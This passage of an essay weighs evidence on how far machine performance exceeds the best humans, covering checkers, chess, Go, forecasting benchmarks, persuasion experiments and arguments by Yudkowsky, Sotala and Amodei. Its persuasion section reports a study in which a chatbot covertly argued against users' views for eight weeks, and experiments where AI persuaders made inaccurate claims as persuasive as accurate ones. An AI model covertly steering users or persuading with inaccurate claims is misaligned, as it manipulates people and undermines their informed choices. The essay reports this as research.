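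Better teaching can reduce the time it takes to learn a field, as it did for calculus, and specialists need to learn only part of it. Specialisation also means that researchers share less knowledge, so a slower researcher who has mastered one part of a subject may never try to learn what a faster colleague knows.

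## Games and tasks in which machines pass the best people

Studies of human ability stop at the best person available to study, so they can't show what a mathematician far better than Terence Tao would achieve, or whether the visitor from the second Earth would have much left to gain. Machines have passed the best people at a growing number of tasks, and their results are evidence of how far performance can exceed the human record.

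Machines, though, work faster than very bright people, never tire and can run as thousands of identical copies. A machine's victory therefore shows that better performance was possible, but not that a more intelligent person would have achieved it.

### Checkers and the limits of a solution

In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. They worked backwards from the end of the game, computing the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. They also worked forwards from the opening until every line needed for the proof reached one of those positions. This gave them a strategy that no opponent can beat.

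Marion Tinsley, the best human checkers player, was already close to perfect play. He lost only three games between 1950 and 1991, and in 1992 he narrowly beat the program Chinook. By 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any person, but even a perfect player could hardly have lost fewer games than Tinsley.

Checkers therefore gives some support to the 2012 suggestion that skilled people may be near perfect play. It gives less support to convergence, because nobody can memorise the solution. The endgame results alone fill 237 gigabytes after compression, and the stored part of the proof has about ten million positions. A child can learn perfect play in tic-tac-toe, after which nobody can outplay them, but checkers players still have to rely on judgement, so the better ones keep winning.

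The solution isn't a complete guide to winning either. Schaeffer and colleagues needed to prove only that each side can force a draw, so the proof doesn't always show how to beat an opponent who makes a losing mistake. It also doesn't distinguish between moves that keep the draw, though one of them may be much more likely to confuse a human opponent. A player who understood people could win more games than one who only followed the solution.

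### How much chess engines gain from searching further

Chess has roughly the square of the number of positions in checkers, and nobody has solved it. The best chess programs, called engines, are therefore approaching a ceiling whose height nobody knows. Chess ratings convert a player's lead in points into an expected score, with a draw counting as half a win:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−lead ÷ 400))

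A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64 percent, a lead of 400 gives 91 percent and a lead of 800 gives 99 percent.

Chess engines gain strength by looking further ahead. In 2013 Diogo Ferreira had the engine Houdini play at different search depths and found that each extra half-move (a move by one side) was worth about 66 rating points. Each extra half-move takes the engine roughly twice as much searching, so each doubling of search adds a similar number of points. Returns to computing power still diminish steeply, because the tenth doubling takes 512 times as much extra computing as the first.

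The gain from each doubling of thinking time also shrinks. In 2001 Ernst Heinz had the program Fritz play thousands of games against copies of itself that searched one half-move less deeply, and found that the extra half-move helped less as both searched deeper. In engine tests today, doubling the thinking time may add more than 100 rating points in extremely fast games but fewer than 50 in slow ones.

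Strong chess engines usually draw with each other. In the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship that ended in early 2019, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero drew 81 of their 100 games. Stockfish won 10 of the others and Leela won 9. The organisers have since used more lopsided openings to get more decisive games. The draws could mean that both engines play almost perfectly, or only that a player can make small errors in chess and still draw.

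The same engines keep almost all of their advantage against people. Stockfish is rated above 3,600 on engine rating lists, roughly 800 points ahead of the best human player. With that gap, the human should score about one point in a hundred games, the equivalent of two draws. The best human has about the same lead over a strong amateur rated 2,050. The gap between Stockfish and the best human is approximate because engine ratings come mostly from games between engines.

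Human advice to chess engines also lost its value. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, says that Garry Kasparov promoted teams of a human and an engine from 1998 and was still arguing in 2017 that they beat the strongest engine alone. By the essay's account, even a grandmaster's extensive knowledge of chess had stopped improving the engine's moves by about 2013.

### Giving a grandmaster an extra piece

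When one side wins nearly every game, a head start measures its lead better than the score does. In 2016 the engine Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, and gave him a different small advantage in each, such as an extra pawn. Komodo won the match 2.5 to 1.5. In 2020 it played the grandmaster David Smerdon, starting without one of its knights, a piece worth about three pawns, and lost 5 to 1. Komodo's lead over a grandmaster was therefore worth roughly a pawn or more, but less than a knight.

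A version of Leela trained to play with a piece missing has since won most of its fast games against grandmasters when starting without a knight. It plays for positions in which opponents are likely to make mistakes. An ordinary engine judges each move by the opponent's best reply. A player who is a knight down loses to best play whatever they do, so this method gives the engine little basis for choosing a tricky move over a simple one. Much of Leela's improvement came from allowing for the opponent's weaknesses, and no amount of knowledge about perfect play would have produced that gain.

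The extra material a grandmaster needs against a chess engine also depends on the time limit. Grandmasters make fewer mistakes when they have longer to think, so an extra knight helps them more in slow games.

### What Go professionals had missed

Go is good evidence that people can stop improving before they reach the limit of what is possible. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, by four games to one. The following year AlphaGo Zero, which learned without studying human games, beat that version of AlphaGo 100–0. In January 2018 Tencent's program Fine Art beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, after giving him a two-stone head start.

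Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) assessed 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo appeared. The professionals had shared much the same core knowledge, and their play had levelled off well below what people could achieve. They improved by copying the machines but haven't caught up with them.

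A Go program that is far better than the best people on average can still have a gap in its knowledge that a much weaker player can exploit. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, beat a leading program in 14 of 15 games by slowly encircling its stones in a way that it misjudged. Researchers had found this weakness by training another program to look for one.

### A prediction about where humans would hold their own

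Go and chess have fixed rules and quick feedback, and most human work has neither. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that machines beat people at chess largely because human thought is slow. They thought that in many other areas people are already close to the lowest possible error, and that most of the remaining error comes from randomness in the world.

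They made two specific predictions:

- AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They were most confident about teams of people, and especially teams with simple automated tools.
- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest.

These predictions allow for machines that can forecast and persuade. A machine that only matched trained teams would not contradict them, nor would one that changed people's opinions without leaving those people worse off.

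*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues in response that speed can't explain every machine victory. Its example is predicting the shapes of proteins, where accuracy was stuck at about 40 percent until the program AlphaFold reached about 90 percent. The 40 percent figure came from research groups that already used computers, so it doesn't measure unaided human ability, but it shows that a whole field of experts can stop improving well short of the limit. The essay also questions, as Yan and Rahal do, whether anyone can tell how random the world is.

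### Forecasting world events

Researchers usually score forecasts like this:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

*Foresight Arena* (2026) gives early results from ForecastBench, a continuously updated forecasting test. Forecasts are scored against an outcome of 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Superforecasters are people who did exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments like Tetlock's.

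| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Someone who always answers 50 percent | 0.250 |
| Best early models, without the crowd's forecast | 0.136 |
| Best early models, with the crowd's forecast on market questions | 0.122 |
| General public | 0.121 |
| Superforecasters | 0.096 |

Models have improved quickly at forecasting. In 2023 GPT-4 could not reliably beat someone who always answered 50 percent. By 2026 the best models had passed the median member of the public and were about 20 percent behind superforecasters, according to Forecasting Research Institute figures quoted in *AI is Not Normal Technology*. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which draws mainly on research published in 2025, also reports that better models had narrowed the gap to superforecasters without closing it.

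So these comparisons are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction but don't confirm it, because they give little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026 and can't show that superforecasters are near the limit. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities would score 0.096 if the likelier outcome of every event had an 89 percent chance. If the events were that uncertain, nobody could do better than the superforecasters. But if better information could have made the answers nearly certain, there was a lot of room to improve. The scores alone don't show which is true.

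Testing models on past events is also a problem because their training data may include the outcomes. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* cites evidence that telling a model to ignore this information doesn't reproduce the forecasts it would make without it. Questions about future events avoid this problem, but researchers must wait for the answers.

### Out-arguing champion debaters

Machines have clearly passed trained people at persuasion in one setting, text conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which persuaders tried to change the opinions of 6,923 people. In three of them, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or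 a machine. The table shows how far each group of persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

| Persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice; typically about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
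| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research on topics they chose | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The human persuaders had good reason to try, since the best in most groups could win up to £1,000. Yet among the 275 people in the experiments with the public and the debaters, the highest estimate for any individual was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI models.

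The coaching directly tested whether rivals can catch up by copying. Debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their own conversations had changed the other person's mind, and read what the AI would have written at any point. They then used about 50% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only about 1 point, which could be chance. The practice lasted only eight hours, so the result can't show what years of it would do.

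The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write replies of roughly human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

The 2012 commenter thought an advantage in speed would fade once others had learned the same things. Here the advantage seems to be almost entirely speed, and it persists because people can't learn to type 300 words in a second, and each conversation ends within minutes, before slower people can catch up as they might over a career of study.

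Speed probably helped by letting the AI make more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across all the groups, persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each additional claim added less. Tripling the claims added about 4 points, and on the same pattern the next 4 points would take more than 100 claims per conversation. But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters matched the slowed AI with fewer than half as many.

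The extra claims were about equally persuasive whether they were accurate or inaccurate, and participants were poor at telling the difference. The AI is therefore better at changing people's minds, which doesn't necessarily mean it knows more about the subject.

### Money, time and self-interest

In the fourth experiment, participants had a conversation and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

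This experiment comes closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's second prediction but still falls outside its scope. They had already discounted an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus, because people often donate to charity willingly. Giving less than a pound to help children is hardly against a person's interests. The canvassers also worked alone and had no prepared text to paste in. The experiment is good evidence that trained people weren't near the limit of persuasion by text, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a machine could talk someone into seriously harming themselves.

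Most of the AI's lead faded with time. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants in the opinion experiments again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead had therefore shrunk from nearly 6 points to 1.5. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

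### When nobody is listening

A machine also has to get people into a conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Others had an ordinary chatbot, and some people in this second group had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

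Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted support for the policy by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while one open conversation shifted it by 21. The experiment had no human persuaders, so it doesn't test whether machines are better than people. But it suggests that persuasive skill matters little when the subject seldom comes up. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments that assign people to a persuasive conversation probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to have one.

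Campaigns face the same obstacle. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one American firm sent over 3 million text messages and got about 35,000 conversations with voters, roughly 1 for every 86 messages. Suppose each message went to a different voter, and the AI moved the opinions of those it conversed with 6 points further than a human canvasser would have. Its advantage would average about 0.07 of a point across everyone who received a message. The AI's larger advantage is that it lets a campaign hold all 35,000 conversations without hiring anyone.

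Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found that they changed opinions more than standard campaign advertisements did. But advertisements reach people who would never agree to a political conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the machines' superiority in experiments is not visible in the real world. Campaigns may not have learned to use the technology yet, and successful covert persuasion would be hard to detect. So far, the machines' large and well-established advantage in skill is not known to have had much effect on results.

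### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics has fewer of these obstacles, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on whether people are willing to accept it. In autumn 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, along with many others. The newsletter *AI #189* reports an average budget of three hours of heavy computing per question.

Professional mathematicians already shared the core of their subject, but these problems had stayed open. More ability settled almost a fifth of them, though it would have added little if the core were enough for nearly everything that matters in mathematics. It is unclear how much of this came from deeper insight and how much from speed or from trying many approaches at once. Some problems may also have stayed open because few able people had worked on them.

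As in other published research, the machine keeps its lead only by going on to the next problem while mathematicians study the last one.

### Brains, evolution and returns to thinking

Theorists have used more general evidence to argue about whether intelligence above the human level would keep bringing gains. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what a mind would gain by using its intelligence to become more intelligent, which he called the returns on cognitive reinvestment. He argued partly from a comparison of humans with chimpanzees, whose brains are about a quarter the size. If every fixed step in ability required a brain several times larger than the last, a fourfold increase could not have made our ancestors so much more capable. For comparison, quadrupling the search would add only about 130 rating points to Ferreira's chess engine.

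Human intelligence probably required better organisation of the brain as well as a larger one. Yudkowsky pointed out that evolution can enlarge a brain fairly quickly, so if size had been enough, humans would probably have evolved from chimpanzee-like ancestors in much less time. Nobody knows how hard it would be to find further improvements in organisation.

The comparison also mixes intelligence with shared knowledge. People can build aircraft because they learned from earlier generations, and someone who grew up alone would achieve far less. Some of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from accumulated core knowledge, which any healthy adult can learn. This makes the comparison weaker evidence about one person's advantage over another. But chimpanzees, like Yvain's dog, can't learn that knowledge at all.

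Critics draw the opposite conclusion from evolution. They argue that natural selection would have made us cleverer if greater intelligence had remained useful, so human intelligence probably stopped increasing where returns fell off. But evolution could have stopped there because the drawbacks of the next improvement outweighed its benefits, even if it would have been very useful. Large brains use a lot of energy and make birth dangerous, and a person can often benefit from a neighbour's cleverness without having a larger brain themselves. Evolution also selects for surviving children, and another 20 IQ points might improve someone's mathematics much more than it increases the size of their family.

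### Sotala on experts and the limits of prediction

Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, disagrees with critics of the idea of superhuman intelligence who argue that the world, like the weather, is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help much. Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason for them to lie near the human level. The size of the human brain is limited partly by the birth canal and the energy supply, which have nothing to do with how predictable politics is.

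Sotala supports this with research on expertise. Experts learn which few cues matter in a situation and use them to imagine what will happen next. The psychologist Gary Klein found that these mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps, perhaps because working memory can't hold more. A machine could include thousands of variables and correct its model after every mistake.

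In one of Klein's examples, a professor predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism, using only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. Less sophisticated experts named two of these causes and couldn't build a simulation. The third variable apparently helped a lot, so a fourth might help too. The professor still overestimated how fast unemployment would rise, because the government closed factories more slowly than it had said it would. Sotala suggests adding the government's caution to the next model. But nobody knew beforehand that this was the variable to add, and a model with a thousand variables would have many more chances to include wrong ones.

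The forecasting tournament provides stronger evidence. Superforecasters were more accurate about events 300 days away than other participants were about events 100 days away. In the simple model of the weather, tripling the forecast range from 6.6 days to 19.9 required measurements a hundred times as precise. The superforecasters surely didn't have information that much better, so the useful range of a political forecast must depend heavily on how well people use the information they have. However, part of the superforecasters' lead came from updating their forecasts frequently.

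Predictability can also change as knowledge grows. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a good theory, and then it became one of the professions with the best-established expertise. Sotala concedes that returns to intelligence probably diminish sharply at some point, and that nobody knows where. The argument is a good reply to the claim that the limits of prediction must coincide with human ability, but it can't show how far above human ability those limits are.

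### Amodei on what else a task needs

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, approached the question through economics in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Economists ask how much output rises when a firm gets one more unit of labour or capital, and Amodei suggested asking the same about intelligence. An air force with plenty of pilots and no planes gains nothing from another pilot. In the same way, more intelligence helps little when something else is in short supply. He listed five such constraints:

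- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, so many experiments can't go faster.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but few new measurements to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that even a vastly better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- **Constraints from people.** Laws, habits and the need for consent slow down even good ideas.
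- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

These constraints help explain why the evidence from machines varies so much. Chess has almost none of them, because the rules supply all the necessary data and a program can play millions of practice games in a day. Political forecasting lacks data, and the events it tries to predict may be chaotic. Covert persuasion depends on what people choose to talk about. A lead at chess is therefore a poor guide to the lead the same ability would bring in medicine or politics.

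Amodei thought that intelligence could eventually get around many of the constraints, for instance by designing experiments that need fewer animals or less waiting. How far this works depends on whether intelligence is mainly speed. If each drug takes one year of thought and four years of trials, an ordinary team that succeeds with its second drug needs ten years. A team that thinks ten times as fast but makes the same choices needs 8.2 years, because the trials take just as long. A team that thinks at the ordinary speed but picks the right drug first needs only five years, provided the existing data are good enough to tell the two drugs apart.
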